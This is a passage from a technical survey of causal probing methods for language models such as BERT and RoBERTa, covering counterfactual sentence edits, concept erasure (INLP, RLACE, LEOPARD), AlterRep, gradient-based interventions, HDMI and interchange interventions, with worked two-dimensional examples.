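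Ravuru and Srivastava take the last row as evidence that a strong association in the data need not mean that the model uses it. The principle is right, but this result is a weak illustration, and the cue is better described as untested rather than unused. The average shift was larger than for two of the cues confirmed on BERT. With only 27 edited pairs, the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size observed.

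### How much of the shift comes from the cue?

The edited examples came from pairs where the cue favoured the correct label, so a negative shift means that the model became less confident in that label. A perfect model should also do this if the edit accidentally changes the meaning. A human reviewer checked 50 of the MNLI edits and found that five had changed the relationship slightly, for example by softening "never" to "rarely". If one edit in ten turned a contradiction into a neutral pair, this alone could lower the average by as much as 10 points, although such mild changes would probably lower it less.

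RoBERTa received the same edited sentences, and its average shift was below 3 points for the three cues confirmed only on BERT. If the edits had badly damaged the meaning, RoBERTa should have shifted too. The evidence that BERT relies on these cues is therefore stronger than the size of its shifts alone would suggest.

The overlap cues have a different problem, because an edit must rewrite most of the hypothesis to leave two or fewer shared words. A paraphrase is harder to recognise as following from the premise than a near-copy is, so some loss of confidence is reasonable. HANS provides the missing evidence by keeping the overlap and changing the correct answer. Together, the two tests are good evidence that BERT relies on overlap.

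A rule can also miss part of a cue. The temple edit replaced "neither" and "no one" with "cannot" and "unknown", which still express negation but are not on the rule's list of negation words. If BERT responds to negation in general, the edit removed only part of the cue, and the shift understates BERT's dependence on it.

### Sentiment and toxicity

Ravuru and Srivastava also tried sentiment classification, where they expected to confirm no cues. The search found words such as "excellent" and "terrible" in two sets of film reviews, IMDB and SST-2. Thirteen cues had enough examples to test on BERT, and none was confirmed. The average shift was 0.7 points on IMDB and 0.3 on SST-2. They explain that sentiment words express the label itself, whereas word overlap is logically separate from entailment.

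Their results on toxic comments complicate this explanation. Insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" are also part of what the task measures, but removing them lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by about 67 points, more than removing any other cue. The sentiment shifts may have been so small because IMDB reviews average 231 tokens and usually have plenty of other evidence for their labels after an edit. An edit can show that a prediction depends on a word, but the competence graph is needed to determine whether it should.

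Removing mentions of race or religion had similarly large effects, of more than 40 points. These mentions are better candidates for shortcuts, since a comment is not toxic merely because it mentions a religion.

### Training against the confirmed cues

If the edits have identified real shortcuts, training BERT to avoid them should improve its score on HANS. Ravuru and Srivastava's best method combines BERT with a small model given only the cues, so that training rewards BERT less for learning them. It also reweights the training examples to weaken the link between cue and label. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 52.41% to 64.99%, while its accuracy on MNLI fell by no more than 1.2 points. RoBERTa's accuracy on HANS rose from 74.48% to 78.56%.

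BERT began barely above 50% on HANS, the score a model gets by always answering "entailment". After the new training, it relied on the shortcut less but still used it, getting about 55% of the misleading pairs right in the first category of overlap, 19% in the second and 35% in the third.

The gain only modestly supports the editing test itself. In a comparison with a simpler version of the training method, cues chosen from single-word statistics raised BERT to about 60.5%, while UNMASK's cues raised it to 63.8%. The single-word result comes from one training run and the UNMASK result from three, and results varied widely between runs. Much of the improvement may therefore be possible without first confirming each cue.

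### Changing grammar in real sentences

Changing a grammatical feature in a real sentence often requires changing several words. Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, do this in Spanish with an algorithm that follows the sentence's dependency tree and changes the article and adjective along with the noun. For example, it changes "El programador talentoso escribió el código" to "La programadora talentosa escribió el código" to make the programmer feminine. They call the results naturalistic counterfactuals because the sentences come from ordinary text instead of the templates used for many minimal pairs.

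Each sentence then exists in both versions, and the average effect over N sentences is:

effect = (1/N) Σ [f(masculine version) − f(feminine version)]

Here f is any output of the model, such as a hidden state or a probability. A simpler, unpaired method compares sentences with masculine nouns to different sentences with feminine nouns, but the two groups also differ in topic and vocabulary. The paired estimates of the effect of gender on BERT's hidden states agreed closely between two collections of Spanish text, while the unpaired estimates agreed less well. Estimates from templates differed substantially from those from real sentences.

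In the talented-programmer sentence, the noun's gender should determine whether the adjective is "talentoso" or "talentosa", but grammar gives no reason to choose a different adjective. Amini and colleagues therefore added the probabilities of each adjective's masculine and feminine forms and compared the totals between the two versions of each sentence. They used the median for this test because individual predictions were noisy. RoBERTa favoured "hermoso/hermosa" (beautiful) for feminine nouns and "racional" (rational) and "rico/rica" (rich) for masculine ones.

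Probes predicted the noun's gender with over 90% accuracy from a hidden state meant to represent the whole sentence. Their accuracy fell to around 60% on a test set that included the edited sentences, probably because they had relied on context that usually goes with one gender.

Breaking such links sometimes produces strange sentences. Changing the gender in a sentence about a woman giving birth to six babies gives "El hombre dio a luz a 6 bebés" ("The man gave birth to 6 babies"). This sentence is grammatical and separates gender from its usual context, but a model may react to the unlikely meaning as well as to the gender. The algorithm also makes mistakes, and a native speaker judged only 73 of 100 edited sentences correct. Amini and colleagues consider this acceptable, though the errors in the other 27 could also affect the model.

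### The same question in different words

In hypernym prediction, the grammatical number of the prompt is environmental, meaning it doesn't affect which category is correct, so a competent model should do equally well on "A robin is a [MASK]" and "Robins are [MASK]". Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues (2020), in *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations*, tested BERT on 576 such pairs, having it choose from nine categories, such as "bird", "vehicle" and "tree". BERT was right on 67.53% of the singular prompts and 44.1% of the plural ones, and it got both right in only 36.63% of the pairs. For example, it chose "vehicle" for "A car is a" but "trees" for "cars are".

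If success on the two forms were unrelated, BERT would get both right about 30% of the time (0.675 × 0.441), so its consistency was only slightly better than that. A control prompt with just the plural noun and the gap scored 39.76%, so "are" added little in the plural. BERT scored higher (78.34%) on pairs that appear on Wikipedia in the exact form "[word] is a [category]". Ravichander and colleagues suggest that it may be retrieving phrases from its training data. This is plausible, but well-known categories are also likely to appear in that form, and BERT may know them better for other reasons.

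Wording can matter even more than number. Hanna and Mareček (2021), in *Analyzing BERT's Knowledge of Hypernymy via Prompting*, tested 863 words with several prompts and counted how often BERT's top prediction was the expected category:

| Prompt | Correct (%) | Correct if BERT may not repeat the word (%) |
|---|---|---|
| An oak is a type of [MASK]. | 16.2 | 31.4 |
| An oak is a [MASK]. | 30.3 | 38.7 |
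| My favorite [MASK] is an oak. | 35.7 | 35.7 |
| a [MASK], such as an oak | 48.3 | 50.3 |
| An oak is a [MASK]. So is an elm. | 51.7 | 57.4 |

The second column explains part of the difference. BERT often completes "An oak is a type of" with "oak", and excluding such answers almost doubles the score. The final "a" in "An oak is a" also works against categories that begin with a vowel, such as "animal". Plural prompts avoid this problem, but they rule out the many plural categories that take more than one token. Adding "elm" gives BERT more evidence about the intended category.

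These results show that BERT's answers depend on things that should not matter. They are weaker evidence that it lacks the underlying knowledge, since the format may be causing the errors. Hanna and Mareček view BERT more favourably than the singular and plural comparison suggests, though they also find its knowledge limited. A fair test should therefore use several wordings and report both the best score and how consistent the answers are across wordings.

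### When the structure is the shortcut

A cue can be a sentence structure instead of a word. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) examines models that associate a sentence structure with a subject area. It defines a structure as a sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. "Where is Paris located?" has this structure, and so does the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?". If a model answers "France" to both, it may be responding to the structure instead of the meaning. It may also be associating Paris with France, so the researchers need a second comparison.

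They trained OLMo-2 models on 21,606 sentences about facts from Wikipedia. Each kind of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, had its own sentence structure. The wording was deliberately vague and expressed only that two things were associated, so using another structure should not have changed the answer. They then tested the models on each fact both in its usual structure and in one from a different subject area. These are the accuracies of the 13-billion-parameter version:

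| Wording | Usual structure | Structure from another area |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| With synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| With antonyms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| With random words of the same type | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrased | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The fall from 0.94 to 0.40 cannot come from memorised pairs alone, since the pairs are the same in both columns. The high score with antonyms also suggests that the model made little use of the sentence's meaning. But structure alone was not enough, since accuracy was only 0.13 with random words that preserved the sequence of parts of speech. The model probably relied on both structure and familiar phrasing, and switching to another area's structure changes both.

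Shaib and colleagues also tested existing models on prompts from FlanV2, a collection of instructions used in training. On a sentiment task with synonyms substituted into the prompts, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy fell from 0.85 on familiar structures to 0.48 on others, and GPT-4o's fell from 0.69 to 0.36. These results are weaker evidence than the controlled training experiment because the researchers classed a structure as familiar if the model had answered the original prompt correctly. Any model that is sensitive to wording will tend to do better on close variants of prompts it has already got right. The researchers also could not confirm that GPT-4o had trained on FlanV2, and they did not test reasoning models.

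### What else an edit changes

Every edit changes more than its target. Removing a negation can also alter a sentence's length, its word overlap with another sentence, and how natural it sounds. A useful control is an edit of similar size that leaves the cue in place. If the control edit lowers the probability just as much, the cue is not responsible for the drop. People also need to check the edits for meaning and fluency, including those in the examples with the largest shifts, because a few bad edits can greatly change the average.

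Even a clean edit does not show how the effect arises inside the model. Suppose that changing "boy" to "boys" in "the parents of the boy [MASK] the door" makes BERT less likely to predict "locks". The cause may be the number of the nearest noun or only the familiar pairing of "boy" and "locks". If the effect persists across many nouns, including rare ones, the pairing becomes a less likely explanation. But repeating the edit does not show which part of the hidden state carried the effect, or whether BERT treated the nearest noun as the subject or just counted plural words.

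Answering these questions requires intervening on the hidden state, but it is very hard to tell whether an edit to that vector has changed only the intended feature. Amini and colleagues give this as a reason for editing sentences instead. Anyone can read an edited sentence and see what changed.

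## Removing or resetting a feature in the hidden state

A hidden state in the standard BERT model has 768 entries, and none of them carries the label "number of the subject". Researchers who want to change that feature first have to find out how the vector encodes it. Most methods use a probe for this and follow the same steps:

1. Run the model on many labelled sentences, collect the hidden states at one layer, and train a probe to read the feature from them.
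2. Run the model on a test sentence up to that layer and take the hidden state h.
3. Use the probe to compute an altered vector h′.
4. Replace h with h′ and run the remaining layers.
5. Compare the new prediction with the original one.

The methods differ mainly in step 3. Concept removal makes the feature unreadable, while a counterfactual intervention makes the probe read a different value.

Suppose the hidden state at [MASK] in "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door" has only two entries, h = (1, −2), and a linear probe for the subject's number has the unit direction w = (0.6, 0.8). The probe's score is h·w = 1 × 0.6 + (−2) × 0.8 = −1. Positive scores mean plural and negative scores mean singular, so the probe correctly outputs "singular".

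### Deleting a direction

The probe's score depends only on how far h extends along w. That part of h is (h·w)w, and subtracting it gives:

h′ = h − (h·w)w = (1, −2) + (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, −1.2)

The new score is h′·w = h·w − (h·w)(w·w) = 0, because w·w = 1 for a vector of length 1. This holds for any h, so the probe now gives every sentence the same score. This operation is a projection, and h′ is the closest vector to h that has a score of 0.

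A new probe may still read the feature. Suppose the hidden states of plural sentences average (0, 2) and those of singular sentences average (0, −2). After the projection, the averages are (−0.96, 0.72) and (0.96, −0.72). They still differ along (0.8, −0.6), and the new probe can use that difference.

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore repeat the projection. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a probe, deletes its direction, trains a new probe on what is left, and continues until no linear probe beats always guessing the most common value. Each new direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones, so for a feature with two values, n rounds give:

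h′ = h − (h·w₁)w₁ − … − (h·wₙ)wₙ

In the example, the second direction is (0.8, −0.6). The vector left after the first round, (1.6, −1.2), is twice that direction, so the second round reduces it to (0, 0), removing grammatical number along with all other information in the vector. A vector with 768 entries can lose many directions before this happens, but each round still deletes information that other features may share.

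INLP also removes only information that a linear probe can detect. Ravfogel and colleagues tested it on word vectors, using 35 rounds to remove the words' association with men or women. A linear classifier's accuracy at separating the two groups fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. For example, suppose that along one remaining direction, singular sentences lie near 0, while plural ones lie half near −3 and half near 3. The two groups have the same average and no single cut-off separates them, but a nonlinear classifier can still tell them apart by their distance from 0.

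### Choosing the direction by a game

INLP deletes the direction that is best for predicting the feature, which is not always the one whose deletion does most to prevent prediction. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) introduces RLACE, which searches for the latter. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) writes the search as a game between a linear predictor with weights θ and a projection P that deletes k directions:

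min over θ, max over P: Σ ℓ(yₙ, θ·Phₙ)

Here yₙ is the feature's value in sentence n, hₙ is the hidden state, and ℓ is the predictor's loss. The algorithm alternates between changing θ to lower the loss and changing P to raise it. During the search, P may partially delete a direction, which makes gradient steps possible. At the end, the algorithm converts P into a true projection that deletes exactly k directions.

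With k = 1, the best direction to delete in the example is (0, 1), which runs between the two averages. Deleting it turns h into (1, 0) and moves both averages to (0, 0), so a linear predictor can no longer achieve a lower loss than a constant guess. RLACE needs one deletion where INLP needed two, so it keeps one of the vector's two dimensions.

For a feature with two values, a single projection computed from the group averages may be enough. In the gender experiments of *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), this projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours.

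RLACE's objective does not explicitly protect correlated features, such as the number of the nearest noun. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) generalizes this objective so that it can handle several features and their interactions at once.

### What BERT loses

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to test which properties BERT needs to predict words. They deleted each of six properties from BERT's last layer and measured how often it still predicted the right word. Before any deletion, BERT predicted 57% to 58% of masked words correctly. Because any deletion can do damage, they also deleted as many random directions as INLP had removed, for comparison.

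| Deleted property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy before (%) | Word accuracy, random deletion (%) | Word accuracy, property deleted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 820 | 71.2 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 675 | 78.3 | 24.7 | 6.0 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 240 | 84.4 | 54.6 | 33.3 |
| Named-entity type | 95 | 90.7 | 56.9 | 48.4 |
| Start of a phrase | 35 | 85.5 | 57.5 | 56.9 |
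| End of a phrase | 52 | 83.2 | 57.3 | 56.2 |

The clearest result is that deleting information about the 12 part-of-speech tags lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy by over 20 points more than deleting 240 random directions did. The result for dependency labels is uninformative because the method nominally deleted 820 directions from a vector with only 768 entries, so nothing was left after either the targeted or the random deletion. Probes could identify phrase boundaries with over 83% accuracy, but deleting that information barely changed BERT's accuracy. When BERT could see the word it had to predict, its accuracy rose slightly, from 94.0% to 94.2% after deleting phrase starts and to 94.3% after deleting phrase ends.

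Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from deletion. Six data points are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the phrase boundaries alone show that a property that a probe can read can be unimportant at this layer.

BERT's errors after the deletion also support the part-of-speech result. Its accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners (words like "the") and from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In some sentences, its prediction changed from "and" to "rotate", from "of" to "say" or from "a" to "final". Elazar and colleagues examined 12,700 places where the correct word was a determiner, a conjunction or a punctuation mark. BERT predicted a noun or verb in 200 of them before the deletion and in 3,982 afterwards. Losing part-of-speech information would produce this pattern, but general damage to the vector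 would not obviously do so.

A second control tested whether INLP had deleted too much. Elazar and colleagues attached the correct value of the deleted property to each vector and retrained the later layers. With the 12 part-of-speech tags, accuracy recovered to 66.5%, well above the original 57.0%. They take such recoveries as evidence that the deletion was selective. But the correct tag of a hidden word gives BERT information it did not have before, and retraining also helps, so the recovery could hide some loss of other information.

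### Information that comes back

Deleting a property from an early layer does not always keep it out of later ones. Elazar and colleagues deleted the 12 part-of-speech tags from one layer of BERT at a time and trained new probes on the layers after it. When BERT could see all the words, deletions in the first seven layers lowered the new probes' accuracy by only 6 to 13 points, while deletions in the second half of the network lowered it by 17 to 46 points. For masked words, later probes reached only 33% to 42% accuracy after a deletion at layer 2, compared with 32% for always guessing the most common tag.

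One likely reason for the recovery is that BERT's nonlinear layers can convert information that a linear probe missed into a form the probe can detect. If researchers edit only the hidden state at [MASK], the next layer can also copy the information back from the hidden state of "boy", which still encodes that the noun is singular.

If deleting a feature in an early layer does not change the prediction, the model may have restored the feature in later layers rather than ignored it. Training new probes on those layers can show whether this happened. Davies and colleagues avoid the problem by intervening on [MASK] in the last layer, after which no layer can restore the feature. However, this method cannot show where in the network the model used the feature.

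### When removal changes nothing

Amnesic probing can miss features on which the correct answer is known to depend. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) tested it on an inference dataset. Each example replaces one noun phrase in a sentence with another, and the task is to decide whether the new sentence follows from the original. "I ate an apple" implies "I ate fruit", but "I did not eat an apple" does not imply "I did not eat fruit". The label depends on exactly two features, the relation between the two phrases and the monotonicity of the context (whether it preserves or reverses that relation).

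These are the results for a version of RoBERTa that scored 79.8% on the task:

| Deleted | Probe accuracy before (%) | Probe accuracy after (%) | Change in task accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between the phrases | 80.6 | 40.2 | +0.1 |
| Monotonicity of the context | 87.7 | 41.4 | −0.1 |
| Both, as a combined label | 64.5 | 20.5 | +0.3 |
| The correct answer itself | 78.1 | 40.6 | −1.6 |

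Deleting the correct answer should have ruined the model's performance, so the last row suggests that the method failed. Rozanova and colleagues suspect that INLP deleted too few directions from a vector that encodes the same information many times over. One other RoBERTa model did lose 16.5 points when they deleted the answer, but deleting either feature alone did not affect it.

Redundancy may be only part of the explanation. Rozanova and colleagues disregard nonlinear information because the model's final classification layer is linear. But a linear layer is itself a linear classifier, so its accuracy could hardly have stayed at 78% if linear classifiers could no longer recover the answer. Either the deletion was less complete than the probes suggested, or the step from vector to answer is not purely linear. The second explanation is plausible because RoBERTa's standard classification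 head includes a nonlinear step.

Rozanova and colleagues then did the opposite, which they call mnestic probing: they deleted everything except the directions that INLP had found. In the two-dimensional example, this keeps (h·w)w = (−0.6, −0.8) and discards (1.6, −1.2). Task accuracy rose sharply as they restored the directions for the correct answer or the combined label one by one, and almost as sharply with the directions for the relation between the phrases. With the directions for monotonicity, accuracy did not rise much faster than with random directions.

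This result shows that a few directions can be enough for the classifier, but not that the model normally relies on them, since the rest of the vector may contain the same information. Keeping as few as three random directions sometimes gave the model its full accuracy and sometimes far less, so studies that compare against a single random choice could reach very different conclusions depending on that choice.

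### Removing what nonlinear probes can read

If a nonlinear layer can use what INLP leaves behind, a better test would remove that information too. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) notes that neither adversarial training nor kernel methods, which extend linear removal to curved boundaries, had fully removed it.

Their own method, LEOPARD, still uses a projection but chooses it by a stricter criterion. After the projection, the whole distribution of hidden states, not just the average, should be the same for every value of the feature. LEOPARD measures the mismatch by comparing how similar the vectors are within each group and between groups. If singular sentences lie near 0 and plural ones near −3 or 3, the averages match but the similarities do not, so LEOPARD detects the difference.

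The best version first removes the information that linear classifiers can use, then applies the stricter criterion. On word vectors, it reduced a neural network's accuracy at predicting gender association from 100% to 51.8%. On BERT's hidden states for short biographies, accuracy at predicting the person's gender fell from 99.4% to 55.9%, close to the 53.5% expected from guessing.

To achieve this on the biographies, LEOPARD kept only 150 of 768 dimensions. A new classifier trained on the reduced vectors predicted the person's occupation with 65.5% accuracy, down from 80.0%. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable because gender and occupation are correlated. The loss may be acceptable in a fairness application, but it is a serious drawback in a test of whether a language model uses a feature, because a worse prediction could result from removing anything in the 618 discarded dimensions.

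### Reflecting the hidden state

Removing the subject's number leaves BERT with no correct verb to predict, so its behavior is hard to anticipate. But setting the number to plural instead should make a model that uses the feature switch from "locks" to "lock".

AlterRep does this with the directions that INLP finds. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, split h into the part along w and a remainder r = h − (h·w)w. They keep r and point the other part towards the value they want:

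h(plural) = r + α|h·w|w

h(singular) = r − α|h·w|w

With α = 1, the plural version is (1.6, −1.2) + (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, −0.4). Its score is +1, the opposite of the original −1. With α = 4, the plural version is (4, 2) and its score is +4. When INLP finds several directions, AlterRep does the same along each one. Since the directions are perpendicular to each other and to r, changing the score on one doesn't affect the others, and every original probe gives the intended answer.

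The size of the change depends on h. A hidden state with a score of −0.1 ends up at only +0.4 when α = 4, so AlterRep has the least effect on sentences where the probe's classification was least certain.

### The relative-clause experiment

Ravfogel and colleagues used AlterRep to test whether BERT uses the boundaries of relative clauses. In "The skater the officers love [MASK] happy", the relative clause is "the officers love". The missing verb is outside this clause, so it agrees with "skater" and should be "is". If BERT treated the verb as inside the clause, it would predict "are" to agree with "officers".

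The feature here is whether a word is inside a relative clause. Ravfogel and colleagues trained the probes on 4,800 template-generated sentences of each type. All verbs were in the past tense, where singular and plural forms usually look the same, so the probes were unlikely to learn the verb's number. The same words also appeared both inside and outside relative clauses. For example, "book" is inside one in "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" but not in "My cousin liked the book and hated movies".

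They then altered the hidden state at [MASK], one layer at a time, using eight directions and α = 4. They measured the probability of the wrong verb as a share of the combined probability of "is" and "are". Making [MASK] look as if it were inside the clause increased this share by up to 14 percentage points, at layer 7 of 12. Making it look as if it were outside reduced the share by at most 2 points, but the average was originally only 8%. On sentences that BERT originally got wrong, the same change reduced the share by up to 16 points.

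The changes had no significant effect on sentences where the clause boundary should not matter, such as those without a relative clause or those where both nouns had the same number. Ten random sets of directions did not produce the expected pattern. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, though less strongly, which suggests that BERT uses a partly shared representation for them.

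The effects appeared only in the middle layers, even though probes could read the boundary with over 90% accuracy in every layer that takes context into account. Ravfogel and colleagues interpret this as another case of information that is readable but unused. This is reasonable for the last layers, but in early layers BERT may also have restored the boundary later, as it did with parts of speech.

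This is some of the best evidence that BERT uses a grammatical feature. The probes were trained on clause boundaries and the test measured the number of the verb, so the changes could not easily have worked by adding "are" to the hidden state. The prediction also changed in the right direction and only in the right sentences. However, with α = 8, errors began to rise in the control sentences too, and the smallest model, which had two layers, did not show the expected effect.

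### Following the probe's gradient

AlterRep works only with linear probes, but another approach works with any differentiable probe, including a neural network. It uses the gradient of the probe's loss to adjust each entry of h so that the probe's output moves closer to a chosen value.

Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, used this approach to change how a model parsed ambiguous sentences. In "The man saw the girl and the dog [MASK] tired", the subject of the missing verb can be "the dog" or "the girl and the dog". They trained probes to read the distances between words in the dependency tree, then altered the hidden states until the probe's output matched one of the two trees. Altering the states to match the tree with the plural subject made plural words significantly more likely at several layers, including 6 to 14. A nonlinear distance probe worked better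 than a linear one, and a probe for the depth of words in the tree did not produce consistent changes.

Davies and colleagues point out that this method doesn't limit the size of the change, since it continues until the probe's loss stops falling. In the two-dimensional example, it might move h along w as far as (4.6, 2.8), where the probe's score is 5 and its probability of plural is 99%. A change this large may damage other features. For CALM, they therefore borrowed two methods from research on adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to make a classifier fail.

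The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every entry of h by the same amount, ε. The target loss is L = −log p, where p is the probe's probability for the target value. Here the target is plural, and p = 1/(1 + e^(−h·w)) = 0.27. The gradient of L is −(1 − p)w, or about (−0.44, −0.58). It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a step towards the target subtracts it:

h′ = h − ε sign(∇L)

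The sign function keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative, which gives (−1, −1). With ε = 1, the result is h′ = (2, −1). The probe's score is now 0.4, and its probability of plural is 60%.

CALM's appendix prints a plus sign in this formula, but the step it describes, minimising the loss for the target value, needs a minus sign. The plus sign would give (0, −3), which the probe classifies as singular even more confidently. It comes from the original use of FGSM, in which the attacker raises the loss for the correct label to make the classifier fail. For a feature with two values, raising the loss for "singular" gives the same step as lowering the loss for "plural", so the plus sign would be correct if the loss were computed for "singular".

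Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time. If any entry has moved more than ε from its original value, PGD moves it back to that limit. With ε = 1 and steps of 0.1, it reaches (2, −1) after ten steps and stays there. It ends at the same point as FGSM because the gradient of this linear probe always has the same signs. With a nonlinear probe, the signs can change between steps, so the two methods can give different results.

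Davies and colleagues used a neural network with two hidden layers as their probe. It took the hidden states at [MASK] and of a candidate word, and predicted whether the two had the relation in question. They set ε to 0.1, a small number compared with the steps above, but its effect on the probe's score grows with the number of entries changed. In the two-dimensional example, the score would change by only 0.14. For a linear probe whose weights were equally large in all 768 entries, it would change by about 2.8.

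They chose this value because larger ones damaged performance on other tasks too much, and even random changes of 0.3 were considerably harmful. Smaller values changed the predictions for only a few test examples. This is a sensible compromise, but it means the size of the effect depends partly on a value chosen to produce one. Comparisons between features or models at the same ε are more informative than the absolute numbers.

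The main weakness of gradient methods is that their flexibility may let them change a probe's output without making the hidden state encode "plural" in the form that the model uses. Similarly, an adversarial attack on an image can make a classifier mistake a cat for a dog although the picture still looks like a cat. If the model's prediction stays the same after a gradient method changes the hidden state, the change may have affected only the probe's output.

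### Pushing the answer directly

A probe may use a different direction in the hidden state from the one the model uses. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, published in May 2026, tries to avoid this problem by not using a probe. Its method, Hidden-state Driven Margin Intervention (HDMI), changes the hidden state to raise a target word's score relative to the original word's.

At the final layer, the model scores each word by multiplying the hidden state by that word's own output vector u and adding a constant b. The margin between "lock" and "locks" is therefore:

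m = (u_lock − u_locks)·h + (b_lock − b_locks)

The gradient of the margin m with respect to h is d = u_lock − u_locks, and changing h by a vector δ changes m by d·δ. This change is at most ‖d‖‖δ‖, with equality when δ points in the same direction as d. So for a step of a given length, moving along d raises the margin the most.

Suppose u_locks = (1, 0) and u_lock = (0.2, 0.6), and both constants are 0. For h = (1, −2), "locks" scores 1 and "lock" scores −1. The direction is d = (−0.8, 0.6), and a step of length 3 along d gives h′ = (−1.4, −0.2). At h′, "lock" scores −0.4 and "locks" scores −1.4, so the model gives "lock" the higher probability.

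Raising only the score of "lock" would be less effective. A step of length 3 along u_lock improves the margin by only 0.95, which leaves "locks" ahead. If the original word's output vector were twice the target's, such a step would raise the original word's score more than the target's. HDMI can also contrast sets of words, such as "are" and "were" with "is" and "was". At earlier layers, it computes the gradient through the rest of the network.

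In this example, HDMI is the only method that changes the model's answer:

| Method | Hidden state | Probe's score for plural | Margin of "lock" over "locks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, −2) | −1 | −2 |
| Projection | (1.6, −1.2) | 0 | −2 |
| AlterRep, α = 4 | (4, 2) | 4 | −2 |
| FGSM, ε = 1 | (2, −1) | 0.4 | −2.2 |
| HDMI, step of 3 | (−1.4, −0.2) | −1 | 1 |

The probe's score does not change under HDMI. HDMI may have changed the subject's grammatical number as the model encodes it, in which case the probe found the wrong direction. Or HDMI may have changed something else that makes "lock" more likely, such as the encoded number of "keys". The model's new answer can't distinguish between these explanations, because it would be the same under both.

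HDMI selects the direction d to change the model's answer, so a changed answer cannot be evidence that the model uses the feature being tested, in this case the subject's number. At the final layer, d comes only from the output vectors of the two words, not from the sentence, its subject or any label for grammatical number. A large enough step along d would therefore make any model with this kind of output prefer "lock", including one that copied the number of the nearest noun or had memorised that "locks" goes with "boy". At earlier layers, d can depend on the sentence, but HDMI still selects it for its effect on the answer.

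The paper evaluates HDMI with separate probes rather than by the model's answers, which avoids the most obvious circularity. The probes check whether the altered hidden state encodes the new value of the feature and whether another feature stayed the same. HDMI mostly did better than AlterRep, FGSM and PGD on these measures. But in ordinary sentences, the subject's number almost always matches the verb's form, so a probe trained on the final layer may partly detect which verb the model is about to produce. In that case, pushing the model toward a different verb would also change the probe's output.

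A variant of HDMI for editing longer texts has a similar problem. In one example, the method changes "his" to "her" in a sentence about a boy who took his own bag, and the model begins the next sentence with "She". The paper takes this as a sign that the hidden state now encodes female gender. But the model had already produced "her" and could have chosen "She" based on that word.

HDMI's direction is still a useful standard for comparing other methods. At the final layer, a step along d has the largest possible effect on the margin for its length. A step of the same length along a probe's direction has that effect multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the two directions. In the example, the cosine is 0, so a step along the probe's direction cannot affect the choice between the verbs. For random directions in 768 dimensions, the cosine typically has a magnitude of about 0.04. If a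 probe trained on the subject's number has a much larger cosine, the output layer is sensitive to the probe's direction, although that direction may still encode the verb's form instead of the subject's number.

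## Swapping a feature between sentences

An interchange intervention takes the new value of a feature from a real sentence. It needs a base sentence, whose prediction the researcher tries to change, and a source sentence, which supplies the new value. For subject number, the base could be "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door" and the source "the boys with the keys [MASK] the door". The test has four steps:

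1. Run the model on the source and save its hidden state at one layer and position.
2. Run the model on the base up to the same layer.
3. Replace the part of the base's hidden state that is thought to carry number with the matching part from the source.
4. Run the remaining layers and see whether the prediction changes from "locks" to "lock".

AlterRep needs a value for α, but in a swap the source sentence determines how far the hidden state moves. The swap test also has a built-in check that HDMI lacks. If the source sentence also has a singular subject, the prediction should stay "locks".

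It is hard to know what to copy. Copying the whole vector at [MASK] in the last layer always gives the source's prediction, because it copies everything the model has computed there. Copying whole vectors at earlier layers and positions, known as activation patching, can show where the information is, but not that it is about number.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose the base has the hidden state b = (1, −2) and the source has s = (0, 2). Copying only the second entry of s into b gives (1, 2), where "lock" scores 1.4 and "locks" scores 1, so the prediction changes from "locks" to "lock". Copying only the first entry gives (0, −2), where "locks" still scores higher.

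### Counting successful swaps

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the model gives the expected answer. The competence graph supplies that answer. If the swapped part carries the subject's number and nothing else, the verb should agree with the source's subject. Here are six invented swaps:

| Base | Source | Expected verb | Verb after swap |
|---|---|---|---|
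| The boy with the keys | The boys with the keys | lock | lock |
| The boys with the key | The boy with the key | locks | locks |
| The boy with the key | The boys with the key | lock | lock |
| The boys with the keys | The boy with the keys | locks | lock |
| The boy with the key | The boy with the keys | locks | lock |
| The boys with the keys | The boys with the key | lock | lock |

Four of the six results are correct, so the IIA is 67%. A swap that did nothing would score 33%, because the last two rows expect no change. All six results are consistent with the part encoding whether either noun is plural, rather than whether the subject is. The fifth row is useful because its source changes only the nearest noun. Without the last two rows, the IIA would be 75%, and the only evidence would be one unexplained error.

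A model can be right on every ordinary input and still have a low IIA. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a tiny network that correctly computes whether two statements are both true. When the researchers swapped the values that were supposed to represent each statement, 6 of the 32 swaps gave the wrong output, for an IIA of 81.25%.

### Learning what to swap

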